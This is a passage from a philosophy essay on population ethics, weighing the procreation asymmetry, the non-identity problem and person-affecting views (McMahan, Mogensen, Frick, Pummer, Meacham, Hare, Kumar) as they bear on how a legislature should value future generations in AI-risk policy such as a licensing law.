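The argument assumes that the happiness of 9.9 billion people cannot offset the misery of the other 100 million. But a defender of the asymmetry has to accept that happiness can offset some suffering. Every life contains suffering, so if happiness counted for nothing, there would be a reason against creating anyone. McMahan therefore distinguishes two ways the good things in a life could count. They could give us a reason to create the person, or they could merely offset the bad things in that life. The asymmetry requires them to offset the bad things without giving us a reason to create the person, which McMahan finds strikingly ad hoc.

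He thinks we can defend only a weaker asymmetry. We commonly think the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give her an equal benefit, and by analogy the reason not to create a miserable person may be stronger than the reason to create a happy one. This weaker asymmetry avoids Holtug's problem. If there are 99 happy people for every miserable one, and the happy lives are as good as the miserable ones are bad, survival is better as long as a happy life counts for more than one ninety-ninth as much as a miserable one. But a theorist who accepts this can no longer claim that happy future lives count for nothing.

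Mogensen keeps that claim in his answer. Holtug's inference assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing always makes a bad thing, and Mogensen argues that defenders of the asymmetry have independent grounds to reject that assumption. Suppose one person exists with a welfare of 5. Adding two people at 1 each does not make things worse, because their lives are worth living. Now change the welfare of those two to −1 and 5. That seems to be an improvement, since one loses two points and the other gains four. So the final outcome is no worse than the first, even though the only difference is that a miserable life and a good one have been added.

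If this is right, adding happy lives can cancel the badness of adding miserable ones without being good in itself. But happy lives may cancel good things too. Preventing extinction saves everyone now alive, but the many happy lives that follow might cancel that benefit, so survival might be no better than extinction. Mogensen's argument also concerns only which outcomes are better, whereas a legislature needs to know what it may or must do.

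### Frick's conditional reasons

Promises offer a model for a reason that counts against creating misery but not in favour of creating happiness. You have a reason to ensure that if you make a promise, you keep it. You can comply by keeping your promise or by never making one. If you know you could not keep a promise, you have a reason not to make it, but the fact that you would keep it is no reason to make it.

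Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, thinks our reasons to give people well-being work in the same way, because they are conditional on those people's existence. We have a reason to see to it that, if someone exists, her life goes well. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describe the account as a conditional principle of this sort combined with two rules of inference. If someone exists or will exist, we may infer a reason to make her life go well. If she could not have a good life, we may infer a reason not to create her. Neither rule lets us infer a reason to create anyone.

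On this account, happiness can offset suffering within one life because both affect whether the life goes well, but the conditional principle does not let one person's happiness offset another's misery. Similarly, someone who keeps 99 promises and breaks one has still broken a promise, which she could have avoided by making none. By itself, then, the principle does not seem to solve Holtug's problem. In the 8% of cases, the 100 million miserable people in each later generation count against the law, and the happiness of the other 9.9 billion does not offset this.

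Mogensen reports that Frick, too, rejected the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, although he revised his position in 2022. Frick also argued in 2017 that humanity itself is worth conserving, like other valuable things that already exist. This would give the legislature a further reason to prevent extinction, but a strict defender of premise 2 cannot appeal to this reason unless humanity's survival is better for some particular person. In the 80% of cases, the legislature has a strong reason to pass the law, because the law halves the number of miserable lives. Frick also thinks we have a reason to create a happier person instead of a less happy one, so the rise from 60 to 80 counts as well.

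Aaron (2022) argues that the comparison with promises fails. One difference is that keeping a promise often leaves the other person about as well off as if no promise had been made, whereas a happy person has a whole life to be glad of. Frick can reply that we care about well-being for the sake of the people who have it, and that if we create nobody, there is nobody for whose sake we should have acted. Aaron denies that the asymmetry follows from this. McMahan's discussion suggests a reason. If we decide not to create Zeke, whose life would be miserable, there will never be anyone for whose sake we refrained either.

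The conditional form of Frick's principle partly meets this point. By not creating Zeke we avoid violating a standard, which requires no beneficiary. But the principle doesn't explain why a good life should merely meet a standard rather than be worth bringing about. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick confuses two meanings of "state-regarding" reasons, which he first introduces as reasons to bring valuable things into existence. Someone can want there to be more happy people and still care about each of them for her own sake. Frick has shown that reasons *can* have the structure the asymmetry needs, but not that our reasons to make people happy do have it.

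### Thomas on risk

Thomas thinks that if only complaints mattered, we should "positively encourage extinction", because any long future will contain some bad lives. He finds this unconvincing. Good lives may justify creating a group that includes a few people with bad lives, even though they cannot require us to create people. His answer to how such a view should handle risk also bears on offsetting.

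Consider four possible futures, each of which we could prevent by letting humanity die out:

1. Ten billion people exist. One per cent of them, already settled, are miserable, and the rest are happy.
2. Ten billion people exist and 1% are miserable, but a lottery determines which ones, so each person has a 1% risk.
3. There is a 1% chance that all ten billion are miserable and a 99% chance that all are happy.
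4. Only one person exists, and she has a 1% risk of being miserable.

Thomas proposes three principles that together imply we should treat all these futures alike. We should treat future 1 like future 2 because the number of miserable people is the same however the lottery turns out. We should treat future 2 like future 3 because every person faces the same chances in both. And we should treat future 3 like future 4 because the ten billion share a single fate, so the choice is the same one on a larger scale.

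So if it is permissible to create a child who has a 1% risk of a miserable life and will otherwise be happy, it is permissible to let a generation exist in which 1% of people will be miserable. Most of us think that creating the child is permissible, though this may not settle what states are permitted to do. By the same principles, a legislature should treat a 1% risk of a worldwide AI tyranny in which everyone is miserable the same way as a certainty that 1% of people will be miserable.

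The move from future 1 to future 2 is the most doubtful. Everyone in the lottery has a 99% chance of happiness, so each of them could reasonably accept the risk. In future 1, the miserable people never had any chance of a good life, and other people's prospects do not seem to compensate them. Thomas could reply that the lottery leaves just as many people miserable, and just as badly off. A legislature also cannot know who will be born or which of them will be miserable, so to a legislature future 1 looks very much like a lottery.

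These principles extend a theory to risky choices, but we still need a theory to extend. As an illustration, Thomas uses a view that requires us to improve later lives even if different people live them, and forbids creating extra people at a cost to those who exist anyway. To compare two options, we add up:

- the difference in total welfare for people who exist on both options;
- the difference in total welfare for contingent people, so far as their numbers match;
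- the welfare of the extra people on the larger option, but only if it is negative.

When outcomes are uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected welfare. In the licensing example, a later generation has an expected 8.8 billion people with the law and 8 billion without it. For the matching 8 billion, average welfare rises from 60 to 80, a gain of 160 billion points, or 16 for each of the 10 billion places. The extra 0.8 billion people have an average welfare of 80, so they add nothing. They don't count as a loss either, because the happiness of most of them outweighs the misery of the 1%. Thomas's rule therefore supports the law unless the delay harms people now alive by more than the gain to the later generation. It also supports a measure that only lowers extinction risk, but only because of the benefit to people now alive.

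The rule has a strange consequence for extinction. Suppose the law left average welfare at 60 in the 80% of cases, while in the 8% humanity survived in a damaged world at 30. Those lives are worth living, but they lower the expected average to about 57. If we divide welfare between the matching people and the extra people in proportion to their numbers, the rule counts this as a loss of about two points for each place in a later generation. Yet the law has only kept humanity alive in some cases and replaced people with equally happy people in others. A theorist could avoid this result by applying the rule to each case separately and then combining the answers, but she would have to give up Thomas's principle that only each person's own chances matter, because it would then matter which contingent people exist in the same case as which others.

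Offsetting by totals may also let happy lives cancel out too much suffering. If 99% of a generation have a welfare level of 1 and the rest live in torment at −90, the average is still slightly above zero, so this method gives the torment no weight.

### Pummer's reasons that permit

Pummer avoids this result by limiting how far one person's happiness can justify another's misery. He starts from the difference between reasons that can require us to do something and reasons that can only permit it. If you could save a stranger without losing anything, you would have to. If you would lose your legs by saving him, you would still have a strong reason of the first kind to do it, but the loss of your legs would permit you not to, so you could choose either.

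Pummer applies this distinction to creating people. The suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, and the happiness in it gives us a permitting reason to create it. Creating someone is wrong if the requiring reasons favour an alternative on balance and the permitting reasons are too weak to justify creating them anyway. Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. We may create her, because her happiness is enough to justify her suffering, but we don't have to.

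It is harder to justify one person's suffering by another's happiness. Suppose a button would create Albert, who has 60 happy years, and Zara, who lives for six months and only suffers. Many of us would think it wrong to press it. But Pummer thinks we may create billions of very happy people even if one slightly miserable person must exist as well. He suspects this holds even if the one person is Zeke, but not if the others would be only marginally happy, however many there were. So he can condemn the generation in which 99% live at 1 and the rest live in torment. It is less clear what he should say about a generation that is mostly very happy, because it has 99 happy people for each miserable one, whereas his examples have billions.

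In the licensing example, the law halves the share of miserable lives and lowers their expected number, which is a reason that *requires* the legislature to pass it. The lives the law saves now are another. The only reasons against it are the losses from delay. A measure that lowers extinction risk without reducing the share of miserable lives is a harder case. The benefit to living people is a reason that requires the legislature to adopt it, but the misery of some future people is a reason that requires it not to. If the future is long enough, the second reason is stronger. Even then, the happiness of everyone else may permit the legislature to adopt the measure, so preventing extinction need not be wrong.

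But the legislature would also be permitted to do nothing and let everyone now alive die. Pummer does allow happiness to weaken, or "silence", a requiring reason that comes from suffering. Suppose that creating Amy, whose life would contain both happiness and suffering, would also prevent a man from breaking his toe. Pummer thinks we must then create her, because her happiness silences the reason her suffering gave us not to create her. On his principle, however, only a person's own happiness can silence the reason that comes from her suffering. The miserable people of later generations have too little happiness of their own, so the reasons against letting them exist are not silenced.

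Pummer leaves open how to add up different people's claims and how to weigh the claims of the living against those of people we might create. He could say that many small complaints never outweigh a death, but this helps only if the miserable lives are barely miserable, because a person who suffers torment for a lifetime has a large complaint. He could also say that a legislature that prevents extinction only *allows* miserable people to come into existence, and that the reason against this is weaker than the reason against creating them. With enough generations, even the weaker reason could outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive. Pummer is not committed to his exact principle about silencing, so he could let other people's happiness silence these reasons too. Then the legislature would have to prevent extinction for the sake of the living. But one person's joy would cancel another person's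 claim not to suffer, which a theorist who starts from each person's own point of view should be reluctant to accept.

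## Whether duties about having children carry over to AI policy

A couple who choose not to have a child do nothing wrong, even if the child would have been happy. Much of the appeal of discounting effects on future people comes from this judgement. If no couple has a duty to create a happy child, perhaps no legislature has a duty to ensure that happy generations exist, or that later generations are happier than they would otherwise have been.

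Whether the judgement extends to legislatures depends on why it is true of couples. Perhaps the happiness of a possible child gives them no reason to have it. Or perhaps it gives them a reason, but the burdens of parenthood and their right to decide for themselves outweigh it.

### No reason to create happy people

In *Genethics* (1992), David Heyd argues that nothing is good unless it is good for someone who can want or need things. He compares people to the metre rod in Paris. We measure lengths by the rod, so we cannot use it to measure itself. Likewise, people give everything else its value, so their own existence cannot have value. Heyd calls people whose existence depends on our choices "potential" and gives them no moral standing. On his view, a couple deciding whether to have a child should therefore consider only themselves and other people who exist or will exist anyway. He applies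 the same rule to governments' population policy, with the present generation in place of the parents.

This is the most direct support for the analogy, but it helps the discounter less than it seems to, because whether a future person counts as potential depends on who is choosing. Heyd imagines two couples on a desert island, neither of whom may interfere in the other's decisions about children. Each couple's future child is potential for its own parents but not for the neighbours, who have to take its interests into account. A government that leaves reproduction to its citizens is in much the same position as the neighbours. In the 80% of cases where humanity survives whether or not the licensing law passes, the government should take for granted that there will be later generations.

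The law still changes who belongs to those generations. In 1992, Heyd thought that future people "of whatever nature" have claims on us, because they will all need food, water and clean air. He would therefore let later people claim decent basic conditions. But he would not compare the generation living at 60 with the one living at 80, because he thinks filling the same place is not enough to make different possible people comparable. In *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* (2009), Heyd is stricter and reserves rights for people whose identity is already fixed, which excludes nearly everyone born a century after the law.

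A serious drawback of Heyd's explanation is that it requires him to reject the procreation asymmetry. If potential people have no standing, a child's future misery is no more a reason to avoid creating it than its future happiness is a reason to create it. Heyd instead explains our objection to creating miserable children by the parents' character or the burden on society. As evidence, he describes two couples. The first can only ever have a seriously ill child, while the second would have an equally ill child now but a healthy one if they waited a year. We sympathise with the first couple and condemn the second, although the two ill children suffer equally. Heyd concludes that we are judging the parents' character. But only the second couple could have had a healthy child instead, and anyone who thinks this matters can explain our different reactions without mentioning character.

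### The burdens of parenthood

Chappell (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that the freedom not to have children doesn't show that happy lives have no value, just as the global poor still matter even though nobody has to give away everything they own to help them. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney, and raising a child takes many years. Not creating a miserable child is much less of a burden, because no decent person would want to have one.

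Some couples would gladly have another child, so harm to parents' welfare cannot be the whole explanation. Chappell adds that people have authority over their own bodies and central projects. A duty to have sex would be intolerable even for someone who would have enjoyed it, and he thinks a duty to have children would be similarly intrusive. Hedberg, in *Unraveling the Asymmetry in Procreative Ethics*, stresses that women bear most of the burden. A duty to produce as many happy children as possible would force many of them to devote their lives to reproduction.

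To test this explanation, Chappell imagines a case without the burdens. A colony of happy, flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, unreachable realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks you have a good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong.

Hedberg reaches the same conclusion from the principle that we must bring about something good if we can do so without sacrificing anything. Heyd would reply that creating happy people is not something good, so the principle does not apply. Hedberg also doubts that we can trust our intuitions about creating people without any sacrifice, since nobody has ever encountered such a case. He uses this doubt against defenders of the asymmetry, but it also weakens Chappell's apple case. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, objects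 that if the people in the colony never suffer or lose anyone, we can learn little from the case about creating real people, who do.

However, the burden explanation does not depend on the apple. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) argues that his weaker asymmetry, on which there is some reason to create happy people, supports the view that procreation is generally permissible. If such a reason exists, someone has to show what outweighs it in each case.

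Most AI policy does not impose the burdens of parenthood, so those burdens cannot count against it. The licensing law does not require anyone to conceive a child. If later generations exist, it will be because their parents chose to have them. Shulman and Thornley's programme against catastrophes would cost each American at most about $120 a year for ten years, a much smaller burden than a pregnancy.

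A law that delays advanced AI can impose much heavier burdens, especially on old people who may die before the AI arrives. But their loss already counts against the law. If we also gave later people's happiness less weight because helping them is burdensome, we would count the same burden twice.

Chappell does allow some partiality. Suppose you can either greatly improve the life of Ann, who is badly off, or create Ben, whose life would contain as much good as Ann would gain. You should help Ann, perhaps just because she is badly off. Chappell finds the answer less clear if Ann is already thriving, but anyone who would still favour her can give extra weight to people who exist whatever we decide. This supports giving later people less weight, but not zero, and even a small weight adds up over many generations.

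### Mogensen on what is best and what is required

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the ethics of having children differently. He grants that a happier future is better, but argues that we may not be obliged to bring it about. He is arguing against Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who hold that effects on the far future usually determine which of our options is best, and infer that these effects usually determine what we ought to do.

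The best option is not always obligatory, because it may violate someone's rights or demand too much of the person choosing. Greaves and MacAskill use what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle to argue from what is best to what we ought to do. On this principle, such considerations tend to become insignificant when enough value is at stake, so we ought to do whatever is best.

Mogensen tests the principle with Transmitter Room, a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we ought to free him however many viewers there are. If each viewer's enjoyment adds some value, enough viewers would make it *better* to let the match continue, but on this view we still ought to free him.

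One could answer that freeing Jones is always the better outcome, because no number of small pleasures can outweigh severe pain. Mogensen replies that it would be better to spare a large number of people a pain slightly less severe than Jones's than to spare Jones. It would be better still to spare a much larger number a slightly milder pain, and so on, until the choice is to spare a vast crowd from missing a football match. If each outcome is better than the one before, then letting the crowd see the match is better than freeing Jones.

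The same series seems to show that we *ought* to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen blocks this by arguing that "ought to do this rather than that" does not carry over from step to step in the way that "better" does. He uses a case about a runaway train that will kill five people:

- You ought to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, rather than let it kill the five.
- You ought to let it kill the five, rather than stop it by pushing someone in front of it, who would survive with a life barely worth living.
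- But if the person on the other track is the one you could push, it is not true that you ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her. Pushing her is worse for nobody and better for her.

A critic could also reject the intuition about Jones, although Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that we are *permitted* to free him. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* defends a more modest principle from Greaves and MacAskill, which applies only when there are no serious constraints and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Because leaving Jones there requires no sacrifice from the rescuer, his case still seems to be a counterexample unless his claim to be rescued counts as a serious constraint.

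Transmitter Room alone does not show that we may neglect the far future, since a better life is not a trivial benefit. Greaves and MacAskill consider whether a tiny chance of a large benefit might count as trivial. Mogensen rejects this because it would mean saving one identified patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. He thinks the real obstacle is the non-identity problem.

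### Hiroko's choice

Mogensen describes a woman called Hiroko who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. He assumes that blindness lowers welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. Most people think that Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better, but doubts that it is obligatory, for the following reasons:

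1. If Hiroko's only options were a blind child and no child, she could permissibly have the blind child.
2. If her only options were a sighted child and no child, she could permissibly have no child.
3. So it would be surprising if she could not permissibly have the blind child instead of the sighted one.

The third step does not strictly follow, because permissions do not always carry over either. You may risk your life to save a stranger instead of keeping a lunch date, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not skip the lunch to play video games. Mogensen claims only that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait owes us an explanation, and he rejects the obvious ones. A ban on having the blind child might be too demanding when the alternative is childlessness, but we can suppose that Hiroko would be equally content with any option. Waiting is better, but that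 does not make it required, because having a happy child is also better than having none and is still optional. Having the blind child may cause a harm that Hiroko could avoid while producing the same benefits, but that does not show she must wait either, because a doctor who can save only one of two patients need not choose the one who will recover without pain.

Next, Mogensen supposes that Hiroko faces the same choice repeatedly. If she may conceive without waiting in a single case, he thinks she may do so every time, and may resolve in advance to do so. The difference in value between always waiting and never waiting grows with every repetition, so no difference in value, however large, would make waiting obligatory. He leaves out people with competing claims on Hiroko, because those claims could only make an obligation to wait less likely.

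Finally, Mogensen notes that few people think Hiroko would have to wait a year to have a child with better than normal senses. He expects later generations to be richer and healthier than we are, so improving their lives will usually mean making good lives better. The rise from 60 to 80 in the licensing example seems to fit this description. But a good deal of AI governance aims to prevent tyranny or mass impoverishment, and our intuitions about those outcomes are closer to our intuitions about the original case of the blind child.

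Mogensen explains these judgements with the same distinction as Pummer, between reasons that can justify an act and reasons that can require it. On what he calls the Non-Requiring View, a happy life makes the world better and helps to justify creating the person who lives it, but never requires anyone to do so. An expanded version adds that the misery a life would contain is a reason that can require people not to create it.

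This view still gives later people considerable weight. The happier lives of later generations make the licensing law better and can justify imposing burdens on people now alive, but they do not oblige the legislature to pass the law. Southan, in his *Summary* of the paper, adds that someone who chooses not to work for the far future cannot use the far future as an excuse for neglecting duties to people alive today.

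### Whether Hiroko's permission extends to a legislature

The weak point in Mogensen's argument is that he sets aside the costs to Hiroko's welfare but not her authority over her own body, which Chappell thinks protects even people who would be happy to have a child. Suppose this authority lets her decide whether to become a mother but does not cover a one-year wait. That would explain why she may have no child but must wait if she has one, and this is the explanation Mogensen says is missing. If her authority does cover the wait, she may conceive now, but a legislature cannot claim the same permission because it has no body.

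We can test this with a case in which the person choosing is not the parent. A technician has to place one of two embryos in an artificial womb. One would grow into a person with a welfare level of 60 and the other into a person with a level of 80, and a couple would be equally happy to raise either child. He picks the first because it is on the nearer shelf. This seems wrong, although nobody is worse off. Heyd would have to say that the choice only reflects badly on the technician. Those who think he had a duty to pick the second embryo should be reluctant to excuse a legislature that makes the same kind of choice for whole generations.

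The argument from repetition is also doubtful, because a permission that covers each choice on its own may not cover a plan to make all of them. For example, you may ignore any one appeal from a charity, but it does not follow that you may resolve to ignore every appeal for the rest of your life. AI policy is more like the plan than the single choice.

Other differences between couples and states matter more for extinction. A couple who have no children put nobody's life in danger, whereas a legislature that rejects the licensing law leaves companies free to impose a 20% risk of death on everyone, including foreigners who have no vote. A company that launches a dangerous system is also more like the person who eats Chappell's apple than like a couple who stay childless, because it prevents the existence of people who would otherwise have existed.

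The public also includes would-be parents. Chappell notes that even defenders of the asymmetry can object to sterilising people against their will, because it violates their autonomy. An AI catastrophe would take away would-be parents' lives and, with them, the choice to have children. So the freedom that explains why nobody has to have children is also a reason to protect people who want them. On a person-affecting view, this reason covers people now alive and others who will exist either way, but not would-be parents in the distant future, whose existence depends on humanity's survival.

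### A defence of the analogy

A defender of the analogy can accept all these differences and still appeal to the source of a legislature's authority. A democratic legislature acts on behalf of its citizens. If none of them has a duty to make sacrifices so that happy people will exist, it is hard to see how their representatives could acquire one. If every couple in a village freely decides to have no children, the village will die out, but its council has no duty to prevent this, and it would be wrong to force anyone to have a child. Spreading the cost over all the villagers through a small tax would not obviously create a duty that none of them had before.

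This is a serious argument that governments' *obligations* need not include the happiness of later generations. But the villagers all agreed to the choice that ends their village, whereas most people would have no say in whether a company launches dangerous AI. Heyd himself treats the voluntary disappearance of humanity very differently from the murder of people who want to live.

Governments also do many things that no individual citizen has a duty to do, such as building museums and paying for telescopes. If citizens want humanity to have a good future, their representatives may spend money on that too. The argument from authority gives no reason to think that such spending achieves little of value. An adviser who follows Mogensen should still report that the licensing law makes the future much better, even if the legislature is free to reject the law.

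## Improving future lives when different people will live them

Even a legislature that is free to reject the licensing law needs to know how much good the law would do. Leaving extinction aside, suppose each later generation will contain ten billion people whatever the legislature decides. Their welfare will be at 60 without the law and at 80 with it, but after a century or so, almost none of the people who would exist in one future would exist in the other. Most people judge the future at 60 to be worse. It is hard to explain why it is worse while keeping the idea that ethics concerns what happens to people.

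### Two medical programmes

Parfit tests this judgement with a choice between two screening programmes, only one of which a health service can afford. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would give their children a disability, and a simple treatment prevents the disability. In the second, doctors test women who plan to conceive for a different condition that causes the same disability. This condition has no treatment but always disappears within two months, so doctors advise women who have it to wait before conceiving. With either programme, 1,000 children a year are born without the disability instead of 1,000 with it. Children born with the disability would still have lives worth living.

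The first programme makes particular children better off, but the second does not, because a woman who waits has a different child. Parfit still thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile. According to his No-Difference View, the reason against a choice that leads to a lower quality of life is just as strong when the people who live the worse lives would otherwise never have existed.

People who hold a Two-Tier View will prefer the first programme. If they give the second programme's benefits one-tenth weight, they should switch only if it would prevent the disability in more than 10,000 births a year. But someone who gives those benefits no weight has to fund the first programme even if it would help only one child and the second would prevent the disability in a million births. Far fewer people will accept that, so the example is better evidence against zero weight than for full weight.

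Boonin denies that such choices are wrong. He suggests that we react to them out of habit, because a low quality of life is usually a sign that someone has been made worse off, and we forget that in these cases it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have clearly understood this distinction since Parfit drew it, and still think it wrong to choose depletion. Boonin's explanation works particularly badly for the medical programmes, because Parfit presents the ordinary case and the unusual one side by side and explains how they differ.

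### Benefits that make nobody better off

On Parfit's wide view, a person can receive what he calls an existential benefit from being caused to exist, even though existing is not better for her than never existing. He can therefore accept premise 3 of the discounting argument and still reject premise 2, which counts a benefit only if it makes some particular person better off. Kumar (2018) explains in *Risking Future Generations* that a wide principle lets us ask of each outcome on its own how good it would be for the people in it. The future at 80 is better for its people than the future at 60 is for its people, and the twenty-point difference counts in full.

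On Parfit's principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Both parts of the principle favour the licensing law if the same number of people will live either way. But suppose we must choose between ten billion people with welfare of 80 each and fifteen billion with 60 each. The larger population has more total welfare, 900 billion points against 800 billion, but the smaller one benefits each person more. The principle does not specify which matters more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that nobody can test such a view until its defenders say how to balance its parts. The principle also gives some weight to extra happy people, whom the discounter wanted to leave out.

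A more cautious view requires us to prefer a happier person only when she would replace a less happy person one for one. This avoids any duty to create additional people. But almost every large policy changes how many people will live, so its defenders need a way to decide who replaces whom when the numbers are unequal.

### A rule for pairing people

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, proposes such a rule. He starts from the harm-minimisation view, which measures a person's harm against the highest level she could have had. He then changes what "could have had" means. According to the philosopher David Lewis, Bob could have been a plumber if, in some other possible world, a person who resembles Bob in the relevant ways is a plumber. Lewis calls that person Bob's counterpart and lets the context settle which resemblances are relevant. Meacham wants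 moral questions to have stable answers, so he fixes the counterparts by four conditions:

1. Each person has at most one counterpart in another outcome, and no two people share one.
2. Anyone who exists before the choice is paired with herself.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. If several pairings are still possible, we use the one on which the option does the least harm.

Suppose we can create either Ada, at a welfare level of 10, or two other people, Bea at 10 and Carl at 5. If we create Ada, nobody is harmed, because she is at the highest level that she or any counterpart could have. If we create Bea and Carl, the third condition requires us to pair one of them with Ada. If we pair Carl with her, he suffers a harm of 5, because his counterpart has 10. If we pair Bea with her, nobody is harmed, since Carl then has no counterpart and we treat him as having zero in the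 other outcome. The fourth condition selects the second pairing, so both options are permissible.

In the licensing example, the rule pairs each person who lives at 60 with someone who would have lived at 80. Without the law, every later generation is therefore harmed by 200 billion points (ten billion people times twenty). Even if the legislature counted just one such generation, it could reject the law only if the delay harmed the 8.2 billion people now alive by more than 24 points each, on average.

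When there are only two options and the same number of people would exist under each, this view always agrees with a simple comparison of total welfare. Everyone has a counterpart, so one person's shortfall under one option is her counterpart's gain under the other, and the option with more total welfare does less harm. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on who anyone is, and a strict person-affecting theorist may object that this is really an impersonal view. Meacham grants that one version of his proposal could reasonably be called merely "person-affecting-ish", but thinks it is worth having if it solves the problem.

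The two approaches diverge when the number of people differs. If Bea would live at 7 instead of 10 in the example, creating her and Carl would do 3 points of harm, so we would have to create Ada. We would also have to create Ada if the alternative were Bea and a million other people, all at 7, because only one of them can be paired with Ada and the others don't count. Similarly, a legislature would have to choose a future with ten billion people at 80 over one with a hundred billion at 79. Yet it would be allowed to choose ten billion people at 80 and another ninety billion at 5, because the ninety billion have no counterparts and so suffer no harm.

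Whether an option is permissible can also depend on what else is available. Meacham considers three populations:

| Population | Harm if all three are available |
|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 0 |
| Ten people at 10 and ten at 5 | 40 |
| Twenty people at 9 | 10 |

If only the first two are available, either is permissible, because the ten people at 5 have no counterparts. Adding the third gives each of those ten a counterpart at 9, which makes the second population impermissible. Many philosophers regard this as irrational, since the third option changes nothing about the first two. Meacham replies that most of us share his verdicts when we compare these populations two at a time, and he proves that no theory can keep all of those verdicts unless an option's permissibility can depend on which others are available. This is a good reply to people who share the verdicts, but it doesn't help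 a legislature drawing up its list of options, because adding a bill that nobody will vote for could make another bill wrong.

### Future people as a description

The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that sometimes what matters is what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never exists. *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen, 2023) retells his main example. Tess, a state safety officer, makes drivers wear seat belts, and a year later injuries in car accidents are less severe. A critic tells her that she has failed the past year's victims, because accidents depend on split-second timing. If she had banned seat belts, most of these people would have set off a few seconds earlier and had no accident.

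The critic may be right about those individuals, but Tess has done her job, which was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. Philosophers say she made things better *de dicto*, for whoever fits the description, though not *de re*, for the particular people who now fit it. A legislature might see its job towards the citizens of 2150 in a similar way. The licensing law would make things better *de dicto* for those citizens, even though nearly all of them would be different people from those who would have lived without the law.

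Boonin objects that Tess's job could be described as ensuring that accident victims lose less health, or as ensuring that they have better health afterwards. We praise her for reducing the loss. Nobody would praise her for steering accidents towards healthier people, although that would also mean that victims had better health afterwards. But the licensing law is like the second description of her job, because the people at 60 have not lost anything. Boonin adds the case of a doctor with twice as many applicants as she can treat. If she ought to make "her patients" as healthy as possible, she should accept the healthiest applicants and turn away the sick.

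Räsänen answers with a water inspector who must send contaminated water to one of two districts. In the richer district, it would lower the health of those who fall ill from 100 to 90, and in the poorer one from 80 to 75. He thinks she should send it to the richer district, so that whoever falls ill ends up as healthy as possible. He treats the doctor's case as different because she is conferring benefits, while the inspector, like a parent choosing between embryos, is protecting people from harm. But giving priority to people who are already badly off explains both cases more simply. On that view, the inspector should spare the poorer district and the doctor should accept the sickest applicants, and neither conclusion depends on making things better de dicto. Boonin's objection therefore still seems strong.

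The approach is also incomplete when population size can vary. "The citizens of 2150" could be ten billion people or twelve billion, and it is unclear whether they are better off when their average welfare is higher or when their total welfare is. If it is the average, a legislature could help them by preventing the births of people whose lives would be good but below average, much like the doctor's choosing healthy patients.

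Hare has a later argument that does not rely on roles or descriptions. According to *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts*, a 2011 discussion of the argument, he starts from two modest assumptions. A decent person prefers an outcome that is better for some people and worse for nobody, and her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Suppose one possible girl would have a welfare level of 60, and another, with a trivially different genome, would have a slightly better life. The two are similar enough to count as the same girl, so a decent person prefers the second outcome. Repeating this step eventually leads to a girl at 80 who is plainly a different person from the first, and transitivity requires a decent person to prefer her existence to that of the girl at 60.

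This is a powerful argument against the discounter, because every step relies only on what is better for the same person. She could resist it by insisting that even the smallest change in a person's origins produces somebody new, but that is hard to believe when the change is to a single letter of DNA. She could also give up transitivity, or deny that we need preferences about these intermediate girls when no real choice involves them. The argument also requires us to match people one to one, so we cannot use it alone to compare populations of different sizes.

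### Wronging people without making them worse off

Perhaps a person can have a complaint even if nothing has made her worse off. In a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would never have existed without the contract. Many people would say that the couple violate the child's right not to be a slave, whether or not that child could ever have had a free life.

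This seems right about slavery, but it offers little support for the licensing law. Nobody has a right to live at 80 instead of 60, and a rights theorist has no objection to a future in which everyone's rights are secure but life is less good than it could have been. The theory also gives us no reason to prefer a larger population, because a smaller one violates no one's rights by being small.

Kumar's account covers more than rights against particular abuses. He relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, according to which we wrong people if we fail to treat them as required by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by asking what reasons people in each position, which Kumar calls a standpoint, would typically have to object to it. A driver who speeds past a parent and child wrongs them even if he doesn't hit them, because anyone near a road has a strong reason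 to reject a principle that permits such driving, and drivers have only weak reasons to want one.

Kumar applies this to Parfit's version of the risky energy policy, in which a community raises its living standards slightly by burying nuclear waste, and an earthquake centuries later releases lethal radiation. "Someone who will live in the further future" is also a standpoint, and anyone who occupies it has a strong reason to object to such a risk. Kumar concludes that the policy wrongs later people even if the earthquake never happens.

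He also explains why it matters that we wrong *them*, instead of merely making the world worse. We usually give priority to duties we owe to particular people over other considerations. If our duties concerning the future were owed to nobody, a government could plausibly put the jobs of living workers first.

The driver does not know whom he might hit, but he knows that the person would otherwise have been unhurt, whereas the community that buries the waste knows that its eventual victims would otherwise not have existed. So besides our ignorance of who will be at risk, the argument needs the claim that people can object to a burden without comparing it with what they would otherwise have had. Kumar accepts this claim and leaves any interest in existing out of the standpoint. A discounter will say that this exclusion assumes what Kumar needed to prove, but she then has to explain why the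 slave child has no complaint.

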